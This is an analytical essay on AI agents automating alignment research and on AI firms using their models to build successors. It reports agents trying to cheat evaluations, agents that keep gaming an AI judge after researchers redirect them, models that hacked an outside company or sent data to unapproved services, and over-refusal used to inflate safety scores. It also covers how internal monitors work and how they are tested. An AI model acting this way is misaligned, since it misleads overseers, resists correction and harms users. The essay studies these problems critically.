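After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' full transcripts, including their reasoning, and flagged cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 (2.4%). One flagged entry reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none was among the methods the researchers reported. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some attempts. The monitor used Claude models too, and it depended on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to escape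 detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In most of the study, a powerful model improved much smaller ones. A company that wants AI to align its successors needs a model that can improve a more capable one, so the researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some alignment training but had missed most of the usual programme. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method.

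In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best contained only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training.

Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri audit that produced both figures, while Anthropic's full training had to serve many other purposes. Sonnet 5 could therefore come close to the full training on that audit without matching it elsewhere. The two models also scored similarly on an index of general capability, at 156 and 158. The result shows that an AI system can do useful alignment work on a frontier model, but it is a limited test of whether a weaker system can align a much stronger one.

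Chen and colleagues list several limits of their study. The benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use. They did not test whether the improvements last after further extensive training on other tasks, and they checked for lost ability only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The 28 participants may not represent the best alignment researchers, who might have produced stronger ideas with more time and resources.

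### What someone approving the result must judge

Wen and colleagues conclude from the April results that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. The August study supports part of this. The researchers compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no measurable difference. This suggests that agents working on a well-measured problem no longer need a person to tell them what to try next. They still relied on earlier human ideas, because all of them had read the published research and mostly refined what they found there. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one known technique.

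A trustworthy score also saves a great deal of reading. At half an hour each, reading all 1,601 of the agents' short papers would take about 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work, compared with five hours for the ten winning papers. Because the score determines which papers win, a flaw in it can mislead even a careful reader.

Anyone approving one of these methods for a company's next model has to know whether a higher score means better behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving one team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark instead of several. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% on a second and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. The method was fitted to one benchmark's style of attack, and a reviewer who saw only that benchmark's score could not have known this.

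A method can also raise a safety score by making the model less useful. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a larger model. The best entry that the researchers accepted scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, the highest of all, but they rejected it because the model had become too ready to refuse harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected entries, 69 failed for this reason. The researchers had added the check in advance because they knew that refusing more is the easiest way to make a model look safer, and an evaluation designer who didn't know this would have picked the 48.0 entry as the winner.

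The approver also needs to know how much damage the checks could miss, which a passing result does not show. The August study disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, and according to Anthropic's summary, the winning methods did not degrade them. But each ability test had only 200 or 300 questions, so the check could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to be noise, but noise alone would probably have raised some of the scores. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues describe the check as ruling out a collapse, not as proof that nothing was lost.

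Small differences at the top of a leaderboard may mean very little. In the Petri audit, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 on deception. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. The researchers audited only four methods for each failure, so they present the pattern as a question. If it holds more widely, an approver could choose a simpler, lower-ranked method and lose almost nothing.

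All these judgements require someone who understands both the behaviour and the test, which supports the claim that evaluation design becomes the main human task. But that task can continue after the agents start work. In April, the researchers discovered the weaknesses in their evaluation by watching agents exploit them. If a company limited its human work to designing the test beforehand, it would lose the people who notice when the test stops working.

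### When there is no score

Some alignment failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in earlier models for anyone to build one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would have nothing to optimise in these cases. They suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation of models will show, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a test.

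Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that much of alignment research is of this kind. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement is unreliable, such as judging from a set of honesty tests on today's model how its successor will behave once released.

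Bowkis and colleagues expect people to find errors in AI-made research harder to spot than errors in human research, even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. Companies train models to produce work people approve of, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals the test to the model being tested. As agents improve, some of their arguments may become too difficult for any reviewer to follow.

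Combining the evidence is a separate problem. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million:

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, and every paper misses the fault when the theory is wrong, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. An approver could read every paper, find no mistakes, and still be far too confident. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same training.

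In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes like these. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because a company may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Mistakes are easier to correct in research that makes models more capable, since researchers can train a model, measure its performance and try again. If agents speed up the research that is easy to score, model capabilities could advance faster than the means of checking them.

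Arcadia Impact's third project used an AI model to score a fuzzy task, in which agents had to gather evidence for a blog post and improve it. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed because the agents were exploiting inconsistencies in the judge's scores. The researchers noticed and intervened three times, asking for new ideas, changing the scoring and supplying a better draft, but each time the agents went back to gaming the judge. By contrast, when Sumner corrected the agents translating Bun, the unwanted stubs stopped appearing within hours. Arcadia's agents had to choose between the new requests and their original instruction to maximise the score, and they followed the original instruction. The team thinks the task may also have encouraged the gaming by asking the agents to argue for a fixed conclusion.

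Arcadia's second project complicates the case for human-designed scores. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they designed harder tests for themselves and used them to produce a correct and useful result. The team considers this its most successful run, and a repeat went similarly. People still had to verify the result, which was difficult because the agents' descriptions of their work had become almost incomprehensible. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that if agents define their own measures, a hidden flaw in one would affect all later research that relies on it.

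Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong supervision can be used to train agents to judge research that people find hard to evaluate. This could work if a method reliably draws out what a strong model knows. But researchers can verify such a method only on tasks with known answers, and would have to trust it on the rest. The April results give reason for caution, since one of the agents' best methods worked on chat tasks but failed on code tasks, and both had known answers.

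An approver who cannot judge a piece of research directly can still evaluate the process that produced it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes this from evaluating the output itself, and expects real assessments to combine the two. One way to evaluate the process, proposed by Bowkis and colleagues, is to test agents on research problems that were solved only after the agents' training data ends. Another is to hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many the reviewers find. Either test would measure an agent's or reviewer's error rate instead of relying on a general impression, but only for kinds of error that people already know about.

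## A company that uses its AI to build the next one

The agents in the last section worked on research problems that people had prepared for them. Anthropic also uses Claude in the everyday work of building new Claude models, from writing code to running experiments. If an AI system could design and develop its own successor without human help, and each successor could do the same, that would be recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how far the company had come, and that autumn Anthropic let outside reviewers examine some of its internal data.

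### How much of the code Claude writes

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative because the method for tracing lines to Claude misses some, and automatic tools produced part of the remaining code. By September 2026 the share had passed 90%, according to Anthropic's amended filing for its sale of shares, quoted in Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026).

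Each engineer also merges far more code. Output per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 level. That figure is approximate, because elsewhere in the same article Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which includes a year when output was already rising. According to the filing, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the three months to 30 September 2026 as in 2024.

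If the two figures are comparable, output per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter. They may not be, because the June figure describes the typical engineer, while the later one is an average that a few people running very large numbers of agents could raise.

Anthropic accepts that the eightfold increase overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that faster coding alone can increase output only so much, though this is his personal view and some colleagues dispute it. Suppose a researcher spends half the day writing code and half on other work, such as planning and reading results, and each piece of code needs as much of that other work as before. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase suggests that people do less of the other work for each line, or that they now write code they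 would once have skipped.

In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that people would have skipped, making one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they also added more than 800 changes for someone to check.

If the output of the team in the first section grew 45-fold and its review hours stayed the same, the team would have 40 seconds to review each change. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck and refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Suppose a change takes ten hours, six to write and four to review. If AI cut the writing time to nothing, the change would still take four hours, so the process could become at most 2.5 times faster. Any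 further gain would have to come from the review. Anthropic has an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change, but as long as review limits the pace, a company also has a constant reason to shorten the human part.

People who use an AI to build the next one can lose track of the work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An employee in that position still has the authority to stop the work but no longer understands it well enough to judge when to stop it.

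### A test of research judgement

Claude is very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system, while keeping the code working. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves.

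Research also requires choosing what to try next, and Anthropic designed a separate test of how well Claude does this. It looked at real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. From these it picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session off track for a while. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

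Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, chance could move either figure by about eight percentage points in either direction, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose the moments behind the 64% figure because the researcher had gone wrong, which gave any alternative a good chance of winning, so the figure does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This result also makes it less likely that the judge simply favoured ideas from other copies of Claude, because it would then have favoured them in both tests.

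The two results together show how often researchers would have to go wrong before Claude's suggestions were better overall. Let p be the share of decisions at which the researcher is about to take a detour, and treat all the others as strong. Claude's suggestion wins half of the time when:

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.5

This gives p ≈ 0.68, so letting Claude choose the direction would help only if researchers were about to go astray in more than two thirds of their decisions. Anthropic does not report how common detours are, but professional researchers probably take them much less often than that. A researcher also cannot tell at the time whether the next step is a detour. The test therefore supports using Claude for a second opinion, which might prompt a researcher to reconsider, more than letting Claude choose the direction.

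Anthropic treats the result as an early sign of improvement. It also argues that progress could keep accelerating even if Claude never develops good judgement about what to research. In its view, most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and each person could direct far more of that work than before.

### Who decides what

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, called "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 4 or level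 3, where Claude collaborates with people who direct it closely, and none was fully autonomous.

Anthropic built the index by examining Slack messages and other records of its work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-made work carries risks. The index also treats all supervision alike. A task could count as led by Claude whether the person supervising it reads every result or only glances at the final summary.

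People still make the main decisions at every step, as Pistillo and colleagues found for frontier companies in general. Anthropic has published much less about how those people reach their decisions:

| Step | What people decide | What the published figures leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Research direction | Which problems to pursue and which results to trust | How often people reject Claude's proposals |
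| Experiments | The goal, and how closely to supervise | How many results a person checks before others build on them |
| Training runs | Whether to start or stop a run | Who approves an individual run, and on what evidence |
| Internal use | When staff and agents start working with a new model | What would keep a new model from internal use |
| Release | Whether customers get the model | How often a risk assessment has led to a refusal |

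The decision about internal use matters more for recursive self-improvement than the decision about release, because a company can use a model to help build the next one without releasing it to customers. In a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. The delay was costly, but Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos Preview in March, when 130 of them answered a survey about how much it sped up their work.

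Amodei was responding to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin had complained, among other things, that a compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its safety policy has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the framework by saying the company needs flexibility.

Anthropic monitors what its models do internally. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action beforehand. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than one billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system reads the agents' transcripts afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

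The second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million. People therefore see about one transcript in every one to two million. That could be a sensible use of scarce attention if the automated stages rarely miss anything serious, but nobody can tell from the number of blocked actions how many harmful ones got through. To find out, someone has to try to get harmful actions past the monitors. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, lists exercises in which it attacked the internal monitoring of Anthropic and OpenAI.

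### What OpenAI and Google have published

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its goal of an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028. In a September 2026 post on automating research, described in Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused some training after its models hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. The pause shows that OpenAI can interrupt training, though in this case it did so after the damage had been done.

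Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Google DeepMind, reported in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 80% or 90%, because the companies may count different kinds of code and credit AI differently. The share of code AI writes is also weak evidence of how much it directs research. An AI system could write all of a laboratory's code while people chose every experiment, or write half of it and choose many of the experiments itself.

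Anthropic has urged other laboratories to publish figures like those in its index. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has automated more of its research than its rivals or has only disclosed more. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let outsiders assess whether AI agents inside the companies might operate outside human control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes this pilot assessment. METR's later study of how far AI speeds up research covered only Anthropic.

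### METR's assessment of the pace

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quotes much of the report on the blog thezvi. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, internal surveys, documents on what agents had contributed on their own, and about 15 interviews with important staff. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive.

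METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

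METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though METR stresses that this number is very uncertain. Most of the help comes from people using Claude as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, says METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

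The index could exaggerate the change. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that it covers tasks a program or language model can grade, and that progress may be slower on the messy, poorly defined tasks that make up much real work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster. However, automating more research could speed up progress further. METR found no major bottleneck that would prevent this over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

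Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates than the index. In the March survey, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, and Anthropic thought the true gain was lower. By October, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated a gain of about 12 times in informal Slack polls. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals do not speed up a company by the same amount. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run.

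The result also depends on models that outsiders cannot use. In an estimate published with its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. Someone with access only to public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had hardly changed.

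### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret even the full evidence, and METR's team disagreed on some points.

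McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive. He argued that publishing them could also give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that METR is worried about. He said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

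The argument about the roadmap is reasonable. If Anthropic has found a method that doubles the pace of research, a full description could help every rival do the same. But Anthropic would make the same redactions to protect its commercial advantage, so readers cannot tell how much of the missing evidence is dangerous to publish and how much is only commercially valuable. McCandlish, who makes the argument, is a co-founder with a stake in the company's success. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that McCandlish is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, one of the two people with the final say on whether its risk assessments are adequate.

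Short of full publication, a second group could examine the same evidence in confidence and say whether it agrees with METR. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give the full report to people who do not depend on the company for access. Either approach would make the conclusion less dependent on one team's judgement, but would still be a much weaker check than those on the Riemann proof, which anyone with a large enough computer could repeat.

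METR has some independence. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for these assessments, though AI companies give it model access and free usage, which it also needs for its other research. A company might not choose to have findings like METR's published two weeks before selling shares. Still, Anthropic invited METR in and could decline to invite it again.

### METR's reviews of two risk reports

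In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. In May, METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that could affect the answers. It had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

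METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, although it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

METR examined the argument separately from the conclusion and found a weakness that would matter for later models, which a reviewer checking only the conclusion could have missed. Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before then. METR went on to measure this kind of speedup in the autumn.

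METR expected Anthropic to correct its public risk report along the lines of METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The process therefore had an effect, but only on a document and only after Opus 4.6 was already in use. The review also notes that the risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR saw some of that evidence through its other work with the company, but most readers could not.

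Anthropic's next risk report, in August, did address partial automation. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic stated that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. In a November review, published with its own assessment, METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. Some of the difference may be due to timing, since METR's data ran to the end of October and included models that finished training after the August report came out.

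### The threshold for accelerated research

Whether the pace has doubled matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company deals with the risks of more capable models, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. The threshold applies if the company either observes or expects such an acceleration.

News reports describe the threshold in two ways. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* puts it at double the baseline pace of development. KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie* puts it at about double the pace that the company would expect without a large contribution from AI. These can give different answers. On the first description, METR's 1.9 is almost at the threshold, and its confidence interval extends well past it.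 For the second, suppose that the 20% of the acceleration not due to AI would have happened anyway. The pace without AI would then be:

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

AI would have multiplied this pace by 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6, which is below the threshold. Both inputs are uncertain, but even the upper end of METR's interval would raise the figure to only just above two. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read the company's policy alongside the report, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

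In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic said it might imminently meet the definition. METR published its report on 5 November, and on 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that METR's report may have influenced the change, but Anthropic had its own data and was already close to that conclusion.

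A threshold based on expectations has an advantage because measurements arrive late. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports Anthropic's admission that it has failed to recognise a significant acceleration until after it happened, and that it might do so again. If the company waited for proof that the pace had doubled, the models responsible would already be in use. But outsiders can check a forecast even less easily than a measurement, so they depend on the company to warn them.

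Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The policy commits it to explore "ambitious and possibly unconventional" ways to reach unprecedented levels of security, as translated from ENTER.CO's *Anthropic*. It also calls for complete oversight of the company's internal activities, described as "eyes on everything". KultureGeek lists automated attempts to find weaknesses, highly secure infrastructure and independent evaluations among the stronger measures. These could make problems easier to notice, but none of them slows the research by itself.

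Anthropic has said separately that it does not expect to be able to safely use Claude to build new generations of frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. It is considering changing the policy to keep people in charge of this work. The statement covers only the extreme case in which people are no longer involved, but a company could keep a person at every decision and still have only nominal oversight.

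### Who can say no

Others at Anthropic besides the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer could refuse to go ahead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes possible vetoes over large advances in capability by the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. But Mowshowitz considers the policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

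Most of this authority leads back to the same people. Amodei and McCandlish are two of the seven co-founders who control a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote on most matters, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust provides some separation because it elects a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The two officers may exercise good judgement, but they share the same history and interests, so their two refusals are less independent than they look.

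Refusing would also be expensive. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, since the company expects to lose to rivals without it. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It could pause alone immediately, but it argues that this would achieve much less because it would mainly change which company was in the lead.

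This reasoning may be sound for the industry as a whole, but it weakens every internal veto. An officer who finds a risk assessment inadequate has to weigh a danger that is hard to measure against an obvious loss of revenue, knowing that a competitor may go ahead anyway.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations within the company. Ghaffary reports that they would have access to its processes, systems and data comparable to that of its employees. The plan is part of "pacing the frontier", Anthropic's proposal that AI developers slow down so that safety work can catch up. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the evaluators are the only part of this proposal that Anthropic will carry out on its own.

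McCandlish says METR's study began well before this plan and is separate from it, but shows why evaluators are a good idea. METR spent 11 weeks on its study and reported on progress that had already been made. Evaluators who stayed in the company could follow a project from the start, learn which internal measurements to trust and notice a change of pace as it happened. They might also see a decision coming, such as starting a large training run or giving agents a new model, while there was still time to object.

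The published description of the plan covers what the evaluators may see, but gives them no power to block a training run or the internal use of a model. It also doesn't say whether they could publish an objection without Anthropic's permission. Needing permission could seriously limit them, because people with deeper access than METR would learn more of the details that Anthropic considers too sensitive to share.

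Evaluators without a veto could still influence Anthropic's decisions if the company agreed in advance to delay a step until it had answered their objections, or let them tell a regulator or the trust when it went ahead despite those objections. The trustees, who help choose the board but don't follow the research day to day, would then have better evidence for deciding when to use their existing authority.

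## Which checks carry over from software to the improvement of models

Outside evaluators working inside an AI company would need checks to apply, and software engineers have developed several that don't depend on reading every line of code. They write specifications, have someone other than the author approve a change, rerun old tests, keep some tests hidden, repeat one another's results, release new versions in stages, and investigate incidents. Each check has a counterpart when an AI system changes a model, but most of the counterparts are weaker, mainly because nobody can read a model's weights or list everything the model might do.

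### A written specification

A specification states what a program should do, so that a reviewer or a test can check the program against it. For the calendar fault in the first section, one sentence would almost be enough: a meeting set for 10:00 must still appear at 10:00 after the clocks change. A programmer can turn that sentence into a test with one right answer.

AI companies also write down how their models should behave, Anthropic in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. These documents rely heavily on principles because no author can list the right response to every request a person could put into words. Two careful readers can agree that a model should be honest and still disagree about whether a particular answer was honest.

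An incomplete specification causes more trouble with a model than with a program. A calendar app does only what its code tells it to do, so its specification doesn't need to forbid uploading customers' files to another company. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes OpenAI's test of its GPT-5.6 Sol model on coding tasks taken from employees' work. In about 1 in 400 tasks, the model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as sending sensitive data to an unapproved service. OpenAI attributed this partly to the model's tendency to assume that users allowed anything they had not ruled out.

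A model can also know its specification without fully adopting it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on documents about Anthropic's constitution, but the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. A compiler translates source code by fixed rules, but training does not guarantee that a model will follow the document it learned from.

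### An approver who is not the author

A code reviewer can read the change itself, but someone approving a change to a model has only the training code, samples of the data and the test results. Much of this evidence comes from the people who want the change approved.

Companies can let people who did not train a model decide whether to deploy it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This separates the people who approve a model from those who train it, though both still belong to the same organisation.

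A rival company has less reason than the developer to overlook a model's faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. But they tested only models that were already public, so neither company could have stopped the other's launch.

An AI reviewer, like the copy of Claude that checked other copies' code in Anthropic's August study, can read far more than a person can. Its review is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the author.

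### Why a model may miss its own family's mistakes

A model tends to reproduce patterns that were common in its training, including faulty ways of writing code, and a reviewer from the same model family is likely to accept those faults for the same reason. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives this explanation and shows how to calculate the effect.

Take an author model that introduces a fault in 10% of its changes, and a reviewer that misses 20% of faults planted at random. If their mistakes were independent, 2% of all changes would contain a fault that the reviewer missed:

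0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

Now suppose that one change in ten is of a kind that this model family finds hard. The author introduces a fault in 55% of the hard changes and 5% of the others. The reviewer misses 92% of the faults in hard changes and 12% of the faults in the others. The overall rates are still 10% and 20%, but far more faults get through:

(0.1 × 0.55 × 0.92) + (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.12) ≈ 0.056

The reviewer catches 80% of the planted faults but only 44% of the author's own. A company that tested its AI reviewer only with randomly planted faults would therefore think it much better than it is. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes dividing the actual rate of missed faults by the rate expected if the reviewer's errors were independent of the author's. Here the ratio is 2.8, whereas independence would give 1.

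People share mistakes too. In an experiment the paper cites, 27 programs written separately from one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The paper also cites research showing that AI judges favour their own output, and that different models' errors have become more alike as the models have improved. Using another company's model should help, but only partly, because companies train on much of the same public text. The paper presents its broader claim, that related models fail together when they write, defend and attack software, as a hypothesis that nobody has directly measured.

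Tools that follow fixed rules, such as compilers and proof checkers, are a more reliable check. When an AI system changes a model, such tools can confirm that the training code runs and search the training data for leaked test questions, but none can determine whether the resulting model is honest.

### Regression tests

A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. After fixing the calendar, the team would keep a test for that fault and run it on every later change.

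The counterpart for a model is a collection of old prompts and tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the risks and safeguards of a model released in September, says the company tested the model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. This kind of check can catch regressions. In November, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, according to passages of the later system card reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi.

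A change to a program's calendar rarely affects its payment system, so programmers can often predict which tests matter. Training adjusts the same numbers that produce all of a model's behaviour, so a change meant to improve one behaviour can alter any other. Developers therefore have to rerun every test, and they can still miss a behaviour they never wrote a test for, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's sycophancy.

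A model may also respond differently each time, so one pass means little. If it misbehaves in 1 of every 400 tasks, a test with 400 tasks has a 37% chance of containing no example at all:

(399 ÷ 400)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Old attacks can also make a new model look more robust than it is. Some of OpenAI's jailbreak tests used prompts that attackers had designed to defeat earlier GPT models. Those models naturally score badly on these prompts, so the new model's higher score is weaker evidence of how it would handle attacks designed against it. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data.

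### Held-out tests and what a pass is worth

That attacker supplied a held-out test, meaning the system being judged could not see its contents or optimise for them. Programmers use hidden tests for the same reason teachers keep exam questions secret. But even in software, passing a hidden test can mean less than it seems to.

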